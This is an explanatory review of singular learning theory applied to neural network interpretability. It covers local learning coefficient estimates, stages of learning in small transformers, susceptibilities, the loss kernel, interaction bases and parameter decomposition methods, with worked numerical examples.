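Murfet has also suggested that an abrupt change during training may have an underlying Bayesian transition, since the same critical points of the loss shape both. He told Filan that transformers with about three million parameters go through four or five stages that are hard to see in the loss curve, but that it is still unclear whether very large models do too.

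The discussion under Skalse's essay suggests a way to test whether SGD behaves like Bayesian sampling. One commenter argued that networks trained on modular addition sometimes memorise the answers even though a general solution exists, which would make no sense unless the two were very different. Skalse replied that a Bayesian learner also gives memorisation some probability, so memorisation is evidence of a difference only if SGD memorises more often than that probability predicts. Researchers could measure both this probability and how often SGD memorises in small networks.

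### Finite data and near-singularities

The volume law and the free energy formula are exact only in the limit as the tolerance goes to zero and the number of examples goes to infinity. Skalse objects that this is the least interesting case, because classical theory already guarantees that any learner of limited flexibility will generalise well if it has unlimited data and fits them as well as possible. The puzzle, he says, is why networks do well with limited data. According to a reply to his essay, only experiments can show how much data the formula needs, and it has worked surprisingly well in a toy model with relatively few examples.

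*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* points out that, because networks have so many weights, the errors in the formula could be enormous for any realistic amount of data, perhaps exponential in the number of parameters. The guarantees also require singularities to be exact, and in a trained network they may be only approximate.

An approximate singularity can make the estimate of λ differ from its exact value. Suppose a model has one weight, u, and K = u⁴ + 0.001u². Very close to zero, the second term dominates, so λ is exactly 1/2, but the first term dominates once |u| exceeds about 0.03. With 10,000 examples, the local posterior spreads well beyond that, so the estimator would return a value close to 1/4. The estimate would approach 1/2 only with far more than ten million examples.

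In this case the estimate is more informative than the exact λ, because it describes the loss at the scale that matters for the available data. The same is probably true of real networks, where exact degeneracy beyond the architectural symmetries is rare. But the theorems concern the exact value, so they do not automatically apply to the estimate. Estimates are comparable only if they use the same amount of data and sampler settings.

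### Networks that are not at a minimum

The definition of λ assumes that w* is a local minimum of the expected loss, the average over all data that the target could produce. Training usually stops before even the training loss has reached a minimum. The sampler can then move to weights with lower loss, and if the average loss of its samples falls below the loss at the start, the estimate is negative. Lau and colleagues found some negative estimates and diverging runs in their ResNet experiments and removed them by hand. They say that these were too rare to change the curves.

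The tests on linear networks address part of this problem. The estimates stayed accurate at weights that SGD found using a finite dataset, so being slightly off the ideal minimum did not noticeably reduce their accuracy. However, those networks trained for 50,000 steps on data they could fit perfectly, which is a much easier case than a language model whose loss is still falling.

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) avoids the requirement by measuring the divergence between the outputs of the altered network and those of the trained one, instead of the loss. This divergence is never negative and is zero at the trained weights, so those weights are always a minimum, however early training stopped. The method also needs only a small number of samples, while the Langevin sampler may need many passes through the data. It estimates the volume of nearby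 weights that preserve the network's behaviour, not the exponent λ, so the theorems about free energy do not carry over directly. But it has an advantage for explaining a particular network, because it counts a weight change that corrects some answers and spoils others as a change in behaviour, even if the loss stays the same.

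## How sampling nearby weights reveals internal structure

A trained network is one of many weight settings that would perform about as well, so a property of that setting may be accidental. *The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) gives the example of individual weight sizes in a ReLU network, which rescaling can change without changing the function the network computes. Researchers can partly address this problem by sampling from the local posterior. They draw many nearby settings with similar loss and look for properties that all of them share.

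Suppose the network y = (a + b) × x has learned y = 6x and training ended at a = 1 and b = 5. The samples might include (1, 5), (2.5, 3.5) and (−0.5, 6.5). Both weights vary, but every rise in a comes with an equal fall in b, so their sum stays at 6. The samples therefore show that the two weights jointly set the slope, which nobody could tell from the values 1 and 5 alone.

*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) starts from the hypothesis that the local posterior encodes a network's internal structure. Averaging the loss over weights sampled from this posterior gives the local learning coefficient (LLC). Other methods use covariances, which measure whether two quantities rise and fall together across the samples, to relate a component of the network to a piece of data or one piece of data to another.

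### Stages of learning in small transformers

A curve of LLC estimates over training is more informative about structure than a single estimate. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) computed such curves for two small transformers. One was an attention-only language model with about three million parameters and two layers of eight heads each.

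Hoogland and colleagues smoothed the curve and marked a boundary wherever it levelled off. A plateau may be a brief pause at one solution, by analogy with the abrupt switches between solutions in Bayesian learning. The boundaries divided the language model's training into five stages, and they then looked for changes in the model that coincided with each stage.

| Stage | Training steps | What changed |
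|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | The model learned which token tends to follow the current one |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | It began to use position and learned common sequences of three or four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads began to form |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, and the model began to learn from its context |
| LM5 | After 17,000 | Nothing significant found |

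The second transformer had about 50,000 parameters and learned linear regression from examples in its prompt. Each prompt contained pairs of inputs and outputs that followed a hidden linear rule, and the model had to predict the next output. In the first 1,000 steps it learned to answer roughly zero, the best guess for a model that ignores the examples. By step 40,000 it could infer the rule. Over the next two stages, up to step 320,000, it kept improving on typical prompts but got worse on unusually large inputs.

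The estimated LLC fell in those last two stages. As it fell, many weights in the model's final normalisation step went to zero, so the model read its answer from only a few dimensions of the residual stream. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the fall, because it makes the output insensitive to many of the other weights. They do not know why the LLC also fell in LM3. They point out that existing theories of how networks develop describe growing complexity rather than such simplifications.

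Similar stages appeared when Hoogland and colleagues repeated the training with other random seeds. In the regression model, statistics based on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, did not show the same clear boundaries. But the researchers looked for changes that matched boundaries they already had, and they had several measures to choose from, so some matches were likely. The stages also miss some changes. In LM2, the heads that later formed the induction circuit began to read and write in shared parts of the residual stream before the model's outputs or attention patterns changed.

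The evidence does not fully support the word "drives" in the title, and another version of the title has "and" instead. Hoogland and colleagues leave establishing a causal link to future work. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the study in 2025, and in 2026 Barez and colleagues still described the evidence as largely retrospective. Once training is over, researchers have matched changes in the LLC to known events, but nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition before it happened.

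### Measuring one head at a time

An LLC for the whole network cannot show which part of it changed. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) refines the measure in two ways. The weight-refined LLC varies only the weights of one component and freezes all the others. The data-refined LLC measures the loss on a chosen dataset, such as computer code, instead of the training data. Combining the two shows how tightly the loss on code constrains the weights of a single attention head.

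Freezing the other weights changes what the LLC measures. The network y = (a + b) × x has an LLC of 1/2. If we freeze b, any change in a alters the output, so the refined LLC of a is also 1/2, and the same holds for b. The refined values add up to twice the LLC of the whole network because freezing one weight rules out changing both in ways that keep a + b the same. The refined values are the same at a = 0 and b = 6, even though ablating a has no effect there. The refined LLC therefore measures how tightly the data constrain a component while the rest of the network stays fixed, not whether another component could take over.

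Wang, Hoogland and colleagues applied the method to the 16 heads of the language model from the study of training stages. They sorted the heads by function into previous-token heads, current-token heads, induction heads and the remaining multigram heads. A multigram is a common sequence of tokens, possibly with gaps, and ablating these heads mainly harms the prediction of such sequences. A standard clustering algorithm produced the same groups using only the heads' LLC curves over training.

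Within the second layer, heads with low values tended to follow simple rules, such as induction or bracket matching, while heads with higher values had memorised more multigrams. The two induction heads had almost the same refined LLC at the end of training, but when it was measured on code, one had a much higher value than the other. Ablation supported this difference, since the predictions that worsened most without the higher-valued head tended to involve punctuation and special characters.

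The refined LLC also led to the discovery of a previously undescribed circuit. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues measured the heads' refined LLCs on text that was generated by a one-layer transformer and contains only simple multigrams. Late in training, the refined LLCs of the first layer's multigram heads fell on this text compared with ordinary text. This suggested that these heads were shifting from simple multigrams to supplying information to heads in the second layer.

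They tested this idea on a second-layer head that matches brackets, by ablating the first-layer heads' output only where it enters that head. The ablation raised the loss on nested brackets, starting at the point in training where the LLC curves had suggested a change of role. By the end of training, it had little effect on brackets without nesting. The hypothesis came from the LLC curves, but the evidence for the circuit comes mostly from interventions.

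This ICLR 2025 study has limits that matter for reuse. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues trust only the relative order of their estimates, not the values. They could not have grouped the heads confidently using only estimates from the end of training, so the method needs checkpoints from throughout training. The clustering algorithm also doesn't label the groups, so a person has to find out what the heads in each one do.

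### Susceptibilities

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, link components to individual predictions with a quantity they call a susceptibility. For a component C and a token y that follows a context x, it is

χ = −Cov[φ_C(w), ℓ_xy(w) − L(w)].

Here w is a weight setting from the local posterior, and φ_C(w) is the rise in overall loss when only C's weights move away from their trained values. ℓ_xy(w) is the loss on this one token, and L(w) is the average loss over all the data. The covariance, Cov, multiplies the two quantities' deviations from their means and averages the product over the samples.

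Suppose C is an induction head and we draw three settings of its weights. The table gives the losses on three tokens and the resulting susceptibilities.

| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | χ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ_C | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | |
| L | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 | |
| Loss on C after ABCAB | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.7 | −0.06 |
| Loss on D after ABCAB | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.9 | +0.12 |
| Loss on a token the head does not affect | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | +0.06 |

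For the first token, subtracting L from the loss gives −1.5, −1.2 and −0.9, which deviate from their mean by −0.3, 0 and 0.3. The values of φ_C deviate from their mean by the same amounts. The products of these deviations are 0.09, 0 and 0.09, and their average is 0.06, so χ is −0.06.

A negative value means that changes to the head which raise the overall loss also make this token harder to predict, and more so than the average token. Baker and colleagues say that the head *expresses* such a continuation. They read a positive value as *suppression*, because damage to the head makes the token easier to predict, as it does for D in the example. But a token can have a positive value even if the head has no influence on it, as in the last row. Baker and colleagues subtract each head's average over tokens before interpreting the values, so zero still corresponds to the average token. A positive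 value can therefore mean suppression or just less help than usual. Their preliminary comparison with neurons known to promote or suppress tokens found no simple relation.

The term "susceptibility" comes from physics, where it measures how a material responds to a disturbance such as a magnetic field. Here the disturbance is a small change in the data. If C after ABCAB became slightly more common, settings with a low loss on it, such as setting 1, would become more probable. The average of φ_C would therefore fall, which matches the negative sign. More examples of D after ABCAB would make setting 3 more probable and raise the average. More copies of the unaffected token would also raise it, because tokens that constrain the head would make up a smaller share of the data. The covariance gives the size of each response for small changes, so a researcher doesn't need to retrain the model or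 draw new samples for each one.

### What susceptibilities recovered

Baker and colleagues computed susceptibilities for the 16 heads of a three-million-parameter language model of the same design. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets and made a table for each layer, with a row for every token and a column for every head. They then used principal component analysis to find the patterns that account for most of the variation in each table.

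The first pattern was almost the same for every head and accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. It separated the starts of words from their endings, so Baker and colleagues interpret it as word segmentation. The second pattern accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it exactly separated the five known members of the induction circuit from the other eleven heads. The same division appeared in all four models they trained from different seeds, so it is unlikely to be a coincidence. The third pattern involved closing brackets and included three heads that earlier ablations had linked to bracket matching, but this correspondence was less clear.

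The analysis returned groups of heads and the kinds of token that go with them. Recognising one group as the induction circuit required already knowing the circuit. Susceptibilities were also almost uncorrelated with the effects of ablating the same heads on the same tokens. Baker and colleagues take this as evidence that the method adds information, but the lack of correlation means that ablation does not directly confirm individual susceptibilities.

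Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, grouped tokens instead of heads. They took 780,000 tokens in context from 13 sources and gave each a list of susceptibilities, one for every attention head of Pythia-14M. After removing the pattern common to all heads, they connected each token to those with the most similar lists and searched for tightly connected groups. They judged groups by conductance, roughly the share of a group's connections that lead out of it. If a group has 1,000 connections and 200 lead outside, its conductance is 0.2. A random group has a conductance of about 1.

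The search found 510 clusters, which often reflect a token's function and not just its identity. Asterisks that mean multiplication fall into different clusters from asterisks that mark italics. "Will", "must", "should" and "would" share a cluster when they follow a subject. To explain this, Gordon and colleagues argue from theory that tokens which follow their contexts for similar reasons should have similar susceptibilities.

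A language model labeled the clusters, and people reviewed the labels. In most of a random sample of 30 clusters, a single theme described more than 90% of the examples. About half of the clusters (259) matched a feature from a sparse autoencoder. These matches provide some independent support, but the autoencoders came from a different model, Pythia-70M, and their features can change with the random seed.

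Gordon and colleagues then tested the same groups of tokens in models of 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The groups still had conductances well below 1, so the larger models also respond similarly to the tokens within each group. But searching the larger models from scratch produced only 241 to 358 clusters. Sampling may be harder in these models, or they may respond to more patterns at once, which would blur the boundaries between clusters. All the models learned from the same kind of text, so a cluster that persists across them shows that they respond to the same regularity in the data, though they may use different mechanisms to do so.

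### Changing the data to test the link

Wang and Murfet tested the link between data and structure by reweighting the training data of a three-million-parameter language model. When they gave more weight to tokens associated with induction in Baker and colleagues' second pattern, the induction circuit formed earlier. Giving these tokens less weight delayed the circuit or prevented it from forming. This is causal evidence about the training data, though even without a theory of the posterior, one might expect extra training on repeated sequences to have that effect. Wang and Murfet also used the approach to influence which of two algorithms a network learned.

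In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied this method to a reward model with nine billion parameters, which scores answers to train other models. The model tended to give higher scores to long and heavily formatted answers. Reweighting its training data according to susceptibilities raised accuracy by 14.2 percentage points on examples where style favoured the wrong answer, and lowered it by 14.0 points where style favoured the right one. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Here φ was the loss on a benchmark, not the loss associated with a head, so the result shows that susceptibilities can predict the effects of data in a large model, but it doesn't show that they can locate the model's mechanisms.

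### Inputs whose losses move together

The loss kernel leaves components out altogether. For two inputs z and z′, it is

K(z, z′) = Cov[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(z′; w)],

where ℓ is the loss on each input and the covariance is again over samples from the local posterior. Two inputs are similar if the same weight changes tend to raise or lower the loss on both. Dividing by the standard deviations turns the covariance into a correlation between −1 and 1. In the earlier example, the losses on C and D after ABCAB have a correlation of −1, because one rises steadily as the other falls. The loss on the third token never changes, so Adam and colleagues set its correlation with anything else to zero.

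If a network solves two tasks with separate sets of weights, and its total loss is the sum of one part for each task, the covariance between inputs from different tasks should be zero. Adam and colleagues tested this on a two-layer transformer trained to perfect accuracy on addition and division modulo 97. The inputs formed two clear clusters, one for each operation, plus a small one for divisions of zero. Covariances between the tasks were close to zero, while many of those within a task were much larger. A single axis based on each input's average rise in loss over the samples also separated the tasks well, ranking a random pair of inputs, one from each task, in the right order 93% of the time.

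This case was easy because the two tasks used separate vocabularies and so had separate input weights. Adam and colleagues also say they don't understand the network well enough to confirm that its two mechanisms are independent. The test shows that the kernel can separate unrelated tasks, but not that it can distinguish two mechanisms for the same task.

The second test used Inception-v1, an image classifier, and 10,000 photographs from ImageNet. The kernel separated animals from objects, with finer groups such as dogs, primates and birds. These groups broadly matched WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a hierarchy. An untrained network showed no such structure. During training, the broad division appeared before the finer groups.

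Some of the closest matches were between inputs from different categories. For example, a fluffy fur coat matched fluffy animals. The kernel's output is a table of similarities between inputs, so a person still has to decide whether texture, colour or category explains a match. Finding the part of the network responsible for the match requires a different method.

### How far the samples move

All these results depend on the sampler's settings. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable LLC estimates throughout training only with a sufficiently strong pull towards the trained weights. Baker and colleagues consider sampling the main limitation of their method and say the effect of the sampler's settings on susceptibilities is poorly understood. Successive samples also resemble each other, and running several chains only partly solves this. Each component needs its own set of samples, so the amount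 of computation grows with the number of components.

The samples still depend on some arbitrary details of the parameterisation. The pull toward the trained weights depends on ordinary distance, and rescaling a ReLU network's units can change that distance without changing the network's function. Two networks with the same function can therefore produce different sets of samples. The sampler also stays near the trained weights, so it would not normally visit a distant, equivalent solution that uses another algorithm.

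Larger models pose a more serious problem. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) examines the sampler in Pythia-1B. With the standard pull, the sampler moved each weight by several times the weight's own size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the trained network. With a pull strong enough to preserve the predictions, the samples followed the prior, which is the sampler's own bell-shaped distribution, and carried almost no information about the loss. Ji and colleagues therefore vary one component at a time and keep the samples inside an explicit region where the predictions stay nearly the same.

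## How a change of representation can remove degeneracy

Sampling nearby weights helps researchers set aside the accidental details of one parameterisation. They can do this more directly by rewriting the network in coordinates that stay the same when its weights move along degenerate directions. Bushnaq and colleagues proposed this approach in a 2024 paper that also described three structures that make weights degenerate on a dataset. They expect the rewritten network to be easier to reverse-engineer because it should have fewer interactions between variables in adjacent layers.

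Suppose again that unit 2 is always twice as active as unit 1. A unit in the next layer receives the same input with the weights (1, 2) as with (5, 0), which disconnects unit 2. The weights (0, 2.5) would disconnect unit 1 instead and work just as well on the training data. For fully connected ReLU networks, Bushnaq and colleagues prove that they can remove at least one interaction for every free direction that comes from dependent activations or from different ReLUs firing on the same inputs. But sparsity alone doesn't determine which unit to keep, so they also looked for coordinates that don't depend on such a choice.

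### The interaction basis

Their solution, the interaction basis, replaces a layer's neurons with new axes in four steps:

1. Find the principal components of the layer's activations and drop any direction in which the activations are always zero.
2. Divide each remaining coordinate by its typical size (its root mean square), so that all coordinates have size 1.
3. Measure how fast the network's outputs change with each coordinate, and rotate the axes to line up with the directions of largest effect, second-largest effect and so on.
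4. Drop the directions that have no effect, and multiply each of the others by the size of its effect.

Take a layer with two uncorrelated activations, f₁ with a typical size of 10 and f₂ with a typical size of 1, and let the network's output be

y = 0.3f₁ + 4f₂.

Principal component analysis would rank f₁ far above f₂ because it varies more. Both activations vary, so the first step drops nothing. (If f₂ were always twice f₁, it would drop one direction.) The second step gives g₁ = f₁/10 and g₂ = f₂, so that y = 3g₁ + 4g₂. The output changes fastest along (0.6, 0.8), at a rate of 5, and not at all along (0.8, −0.6). The last step drops the second direction and multiplies the first by 5, which leaves the single coordinate

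5 × (0.6g₁ + 0.8g₂) = 3g₁ + 4g₂ = y.

Now suppose that the layer stores f₁ + f₂ and f₂ instead, and that the next layer's weights change from (0.3, 4) to (0.3, 3.7) to compensate. The neurons and weights are different, but the four steps still return y. Bushnaq and colleagues prove that the result is the same after any invertible linear change of this kind, up to reversing the axes, unless two directions have exactly the same effect. If the network's outputs were g₁ and g₂, for example, any rotation of the two axes would work equally well, and the method could not distinguish g₁ and g₂ from combinations of them.

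The basis also leaves some degeneracy because it ignores ReLUs that fire together. Its derivation assumes that activations and gradients are statistically independent and that different layers are independent of each other, which Bushnaq and colleagues call strong assumptions.

### Counting parameters at a finite tolerance

In a real network almost no direction is exactly unused, so someone has to decide how small an effect is negligible. The exact local learning coefficient leaves no room for that decision, and it ignores changes in a network's answers that leave the loss the same. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make two changes. They replace the training loss with a behavioural loss,

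L_B(w) = average of ‖f_w(x) − f_w*(x)‖²,

which compares the altered network's outputs with those at the trained weights w*, so that w* is always a minimum. They then measure the exponent at a chosen tolerance ε, where V(ε) is the volume of weights with a behavioural loss below ε:

λ_B(ε) = ε × d log V(ε)/dε.

The effective parameter count is twice this value. For a regular model, it is close to the number of weights when the tolerance is small. The loss u⁴ + 0.001u² has one weight, and its effective parameter count is about 0.52 at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ and 0.99 at 10⁻⁸, where the squared term dominates.

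The same reasoning applies to activation directions that are nearly unused. If activations along a direction are typically about 0.01 in size, changing an output weight on that direction by 1 changes the output by about 0.01 and adds about 0.0001 to the behavioural loss. Whether that weight counts as free depends on the tolerance. Bushnaq and colleagues don't fix a tolerance but suggest matching it to the question, for instance by using the variation between networks trained from different seeds. They conjecture that a description with all degeneracy removed would need exactly as many parameters as the effective count.

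### Why modular networks may be more degenerate

The effective count also gives a reason to expect modules, parts of a network that interact little with each other. If two modules share no variables, a change in one that leaves the loss unchanged will do so whatever happens in the other, so their freedoms add up. Freedoms that interact reduce the effective count by less. For example, the loss u²v² is zero along two crossing lines, and its effective count is 1 instead of the 0 that two independent freedoms would give.

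Suppose one module outputs (a + b) × x. On its own, this module is degenerate, because raising a by 1 and lowering b by 1 leaves its output unchanged. If a second module reads a × x and multiplies it by c, the same adjustment changes the second module's output, which removes that degeneracy. By this argument, connections between modules reduce degeneracy, so a learner biased towards degenerate solutions should favour modular ones.

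The argument holds c fixed. If c can change too, the second module can compensate for a larger a with a smaller c, and there is again a free direction. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this gap and do not conclude that modular networks are more degenerate overall. They add that, for many tasks, the most degenerate good solution may not be modular.

Weak connections should cost less than strong ones. On the simplifying assumption that connections act independently, a connection of strength w destroys a share

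1 − 2 log w / log ε

of the freedom that a connection of strength 1 would destroy. At a tolerance of 0.0001, the share is a half for a strength of 0.1 and zero for a strength of 0.01. Two connections of strength 0.1 therefore cost as much as one of strength 1. Bushnaq and colleagues propose to find a network's modules by dividing it where the total of these logarithmic costs is lowest.

### Tests against principal components

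In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tested a version of the method that needs less computation. It works backwards from the last layer, measuring each direction's effect on the next layer instead of on the final output. They scored every interaction between directions in neighbouring layers by strength, deleted the weakest first, and counted how many had to remain for the network to perform as before. They used plain principal components as the baseline.

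The experiment on addition modulo 113 used five transformers trained from different seeds. The new basis needed fewer interactions across the attention layer in all five, but fewer across the MLP in only three. It was better at leaving out directions that later layers ignore. In the middle layer, the five networks together had about 14 such directions among their principal components and three in the new basis.

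However, the directions in the new basis were no easier to interpret than principal components. These networks work with waves of several frequencies, so an interpretable direction should follow just one. Among the ten most important directions in each of three layers, 74 of 150 followed a single frequency in the new basis, compared with 68 of the principal components. Without one seed, the counts were 61 in the new basis and 63 for principal components. Modules matched the frequencies well in one hand-picked network but not reliably in the others.

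The best results came from small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle. The new basis gave sparser interactions in every layer of all five networks. In one network, 25 interactions between each pair of neighbouring layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of its original value. A single direction in each layer separated animals from vehicles, while principal components spread this distinction over several directions.

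Bushnaq and colleagues tested that interpretation by setting the activation along the direction to its average for animals or for vehicles, whichever was correct. Accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. This is good evidence that the later layers use the direction to distinguish animals from vehicles, but it does not show that the network was repaired, because the intervention supplies part of the answer. The networks were also weak, only a little better than a simple classifier that works directly on the pixels.

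The method gave little benefit on language models. The first four directions in GPT-2 small tracked the position of a token in the text, and principal component analysis gave the same result. Most of the other directions had no clear meaning. In either basis, Bushnaq and colleagues could delete 80–95% of the interactions before the loss rose by 0.1, and the advantage of the new basis was small and noisy. The advantage was more consistent in TinyStories-1M, a much smaller model. They found no modules in either model's interactions and concluded that the method in its current form is not applicable to large language models.

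These coordinates are nearly unique by construction, so the result on language models shows that an almost unique description can still be hard to understand. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect the cause is the method's assumption that a layer has no more features than neurons. If a layer of a language model represents more features than it has neurons, no rotation of the axes can give each feature its own axis.

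### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition drops this assumption and divides the weights instead of the activations. Dan Braun and colleagues introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in 2025. As *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes it, APD learns a set of components, each the size of the network's full set of weights, that must add up to the original weights. For each input, it estimates how much each component contributes to the output and keeps only the largest contributors active, which together should reproduce the network's output.

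Storing many copies of a network's weights is expensive. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), which Bushnaq, Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey proposed later that year, splits each weight matrix into rank-one parts:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part of the matrix, called a subcomponent, reads one direction v from the activations and writes one direction u. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns. A second network learns to predict how important each subcomponent is on each input, so the number of active subcomponents does not have to be fixed in advance.

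A weight matrix can be split into parts that sum to it in more than one way. For example, the matrix that copies two activations unchanged is the sum of a part that copies the first and a part that copies the second. It is also the sum of a part that writes their average to both positions and a part that adds half their difference to the first position and subtracts it from the second. If only one activation is nonzero at a time, each input needs one part of the first split but both parts of the second. If the activations are always equal or opposite, the second split is sparser. If they vary freely in all directions, neither split has an advantage.

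In APD, the choice of split therefore depends on how many components may be active and how the researcher measures their simplicity. In SPD, it depends on the restriction to rank-one parts and the penalty on importance. Both methods have recovered known mechanisms in toy models, but the data and design of those models made one split clearly better than the others.

### Removing the unneeded parts in any combination

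Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a third version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), to a whole language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. As in SPD, each part gets an importance g between 0 and 1 for each token. The method multiplies each part by a number m between g and 1, and the output should stay nearly the same for every permitted combination of these numbers. The lower a part's g, the more it can shrink, from not at all at g = 1 to any amount at g = 0.

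Testing all combinations is stricter than removing every unneeded part at once. If two parts add 3 and −3 to a logit, removing both has no effect but removing only one changes the logit by 3, so VPD has to count both as important. Random tests can miss such cancellation when there are many parts. If 50 parts each add 0.1 and another 50 each subtract 0.1, shrinking all of them by random amounts typically changes the total by about 0.3, but removing only the 50 positive parts changes it by 5. VPD therefore tests random combinations and searches for the most damaging ones.

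Its training objective has five terms. Two penalise changes in the output when parts are removed, either at random or adversarially. The third penalises the total importance of the parts, so that few are needed per token, and the fourth penalises any difference between the original weights and the sum of the parts.

The fifth term is a penalty that encourages simplicity, because rank-one parts can still combine unrelated functions. Two mechanisms that write to the same direction can merge into one part, since uv₁ᵀ + uv₂ᵀ = u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ. If each is needed on a different set of 100 tokens, the total importance is 200 whether they are merged or separate. When every importance is 0 or 1, the extra penalty multiplies a part's total importance by log₂(1 + that total). This gives about 1,530 for the merged part and about 1,332 for the two separate parts together, so splitting them lowers the objective.

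The decomposition of the language model used about 10,000 parts, and an average of 205 were important for any one token. The table shows the model's loss with different parts active and the percentage of training the original model needed to reach the same loss.

| Parts active | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant parts shrunk at random | 2.84 | 27% |
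| Only parts with some importance | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The few important parts reproduce much of the model's behaviour, but they miss a good deal of what it learned in the last 88% of its training. Removing certain combinations of supposedly unimportant parts can also change the output a great deal. When a search looked for damaging combinations, the divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps and 40 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues want the output to be more robust than this, but not completely robust, because that would require treating parts as important even if they matter only in extremely rare combinations.

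Attributing a behaviour to a single attention head can miss part of the mechanism. One head in the model mostly attends to the previous token, but other heads in the same layer do so to a lesser degree. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to one part of the query matrix and one part of the key matrix, each spanning several heads. Removing that query part greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing any other query part hardly changed it.

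### Agreement between runs

As a dictionary of features grows, a broad feature tends to split into several narrow ones. VPD seems to avoid this. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available parts from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 by a stricter count. They compared this with transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders and use a dictionary of features to predict an MLP's output from its input. The number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size.

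The number of parts can be stable across runs even if the parts themselves differ. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with different random seeds, matched each direction in one run to the most similar direction in another, and averaged the cosine similarities. A value of 1 would mean every direction had an exact match. The average was 0.52 for the directions that parts read and 0.48 for those they write, compared with about 0.13 before training. The directions are therefore much more similar across runs than chance would explain, but a typical best match is still about 60° away.

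Transcoders scored 0.81 when each was trained as usual to reproduce the activations of its own layer, but 0.44 when they were trained on the final output, as VPD is. Much of VPD's disagreement may therefore come from training only on the final output, which leaves the intermediate activations freer to vary. As with sparse autoencoders, a high score does not mean the features are the model's own units.

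Low agreement between runs also weakens one piece of evidence against splitting. Only 2.7% of the parts from the smallest VPD run had more than one match in the largest, whereas 57% of the features in a small transcoder had several matches in a bigger one. But parts that rarely match anything across runs will also rarely have two matches, so the steady number of parts in use is better evidence against splitting.

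Some ambiguity would remain even if the optimisation worked perfectly. Suppose either of two parts can produce the right output alone, as in an OR gate. VPD can mark the first as important and the second as removable, or the reverse, and both answers satisfy its conditions and score the same on its objective. VPD can therefore miss a redundant part that would matter if the other failed.

Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct decomposition and think that many equally good ones may exist, all faithful to the network. They value faithfulness above agreement between runs with different seeds. They also say that nobody has a principled general measure of how simple a part's computation is, and that they have no reason to believe their own penalties are the best. The claim that one query part and one key part carry attention to the previous token would therefore be stronger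 if a comparable pair appeared in other runs and under other reasonable penalties.

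## Whether loss geometry matches a known mechanism

The shape of the loss around a trained network helps explain the network only if that shape depends on the mechanism and not just on the behaviour. Researchers can test this on networks whose mechanism they know from other evidence. If interventions show that a network relies heavily on an attention head for a task, the data should also constrain that head's weights tightly. If two networks give the same answers by different methods, the loss around them should differ, for instance in the local learning coefficient (LLC, λ), which is lower when the weights can vary more without raising the loss.

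### Programs that misread their own code

Programs are a good first case because their mechanisms can be inspected. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2026) studies Turing machines, simple computers that move along a tape of symbols one square at a time. A Turing machine's code is a table that gives the symbol to write, the next state and the direction to move for each combination of internal state and current symbol. A universal Turing machine can run any other Turing machine by reading that machine's table from another tape.

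A table is discrete, so it has no neighbours with slightly higher loss. Murfet and Troiani supply some by letting the universal machine misread the table. An entry that says "accept" might come out as "accept" with probability 1 − w and as "reject" with probability w, and the machine draws a fresh reading every time it consults the entry. The original program is the point where all the error probabilities are zero. Around that point, they study

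H = average over inputs of (probability of a wrong answer)².

Apart from a technical adjustment to avoid probabilities of exactly zero, H stays within constant factors of the divergence K that defines λ, so the two give the same λ.

Their example is a program that accepts a string of As and Bs if it contains an A. The program starts on the first letter in the state "reject". If it reads a B, it moves right, and if it reads an A, it switches to "accept" and stays where it is. Suppose the machine running the program can misread only the instruction to switch, and the program runs for two steps on A, B, AB, BA, AA or BB.

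- On B and BB there is no A, so the misreading does no harm.
- On BA the program reaches the A in its second and last step. One misreading gives the wrong answer, with probability w.
- On A, AB and AA the program reads an A in its first step. After a misreading it is still on that A and can switch in the second step, so one misreading does no harm.

If the six strings are equally likely, H is w²/6 plus terms in higher powers of w, and λ is 1/2 for this entry.

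Murfet and Troiani also examine another program for the same task, which erases letters and moves left after reading an A. For this entry, this program has the same H to second order and the same λ. So two programs that work differently can have the same geometry in some directions, and a researcher would have to examine other entries to tell them apart.

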